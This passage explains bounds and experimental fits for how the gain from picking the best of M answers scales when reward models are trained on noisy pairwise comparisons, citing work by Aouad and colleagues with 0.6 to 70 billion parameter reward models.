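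The part of the limit that depends on M grows very slowly. If p = 1 and K is not the constraint, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%. This limit applies even to perfect labels, so noise does not change it. Noise does affect the gain that Aouad and colleagues prove is achievable, which has the same square-root form but is multiplied by a constant that depends on s/v. They prove this by comparing every pair in a set of answers and ranking each answer by its share of wins, so that the noise averages out as the set grows. The guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice, because when s = v, the proof's bound on the utility lost to noise falls below a tenth of v only once the set has about 10³⁹ answers.

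Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true utilities and trained smaller reward models on its choices, with and without logistic noise. The noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They then fitted a straight line in √(ln M) to the best gain achieved at each of ten values of M. For a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters that picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, R² was 0.992 without noise and 0.951 with it. For one with 1.7 billion parameters, R² was 0.989 without noise and 0.963 with it.

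The square-root form fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. When the labels were free of noise, statistical tests also favoured it over a line in ln M for the larger reward models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest model the tests did not distinguish between the two forms, and with noisy labels the line in ln M fitted marginally better, with an R² of 0.954. R² describes only the shape of the curve, so noise can greatly reduce utility at every M even when the fit is good.
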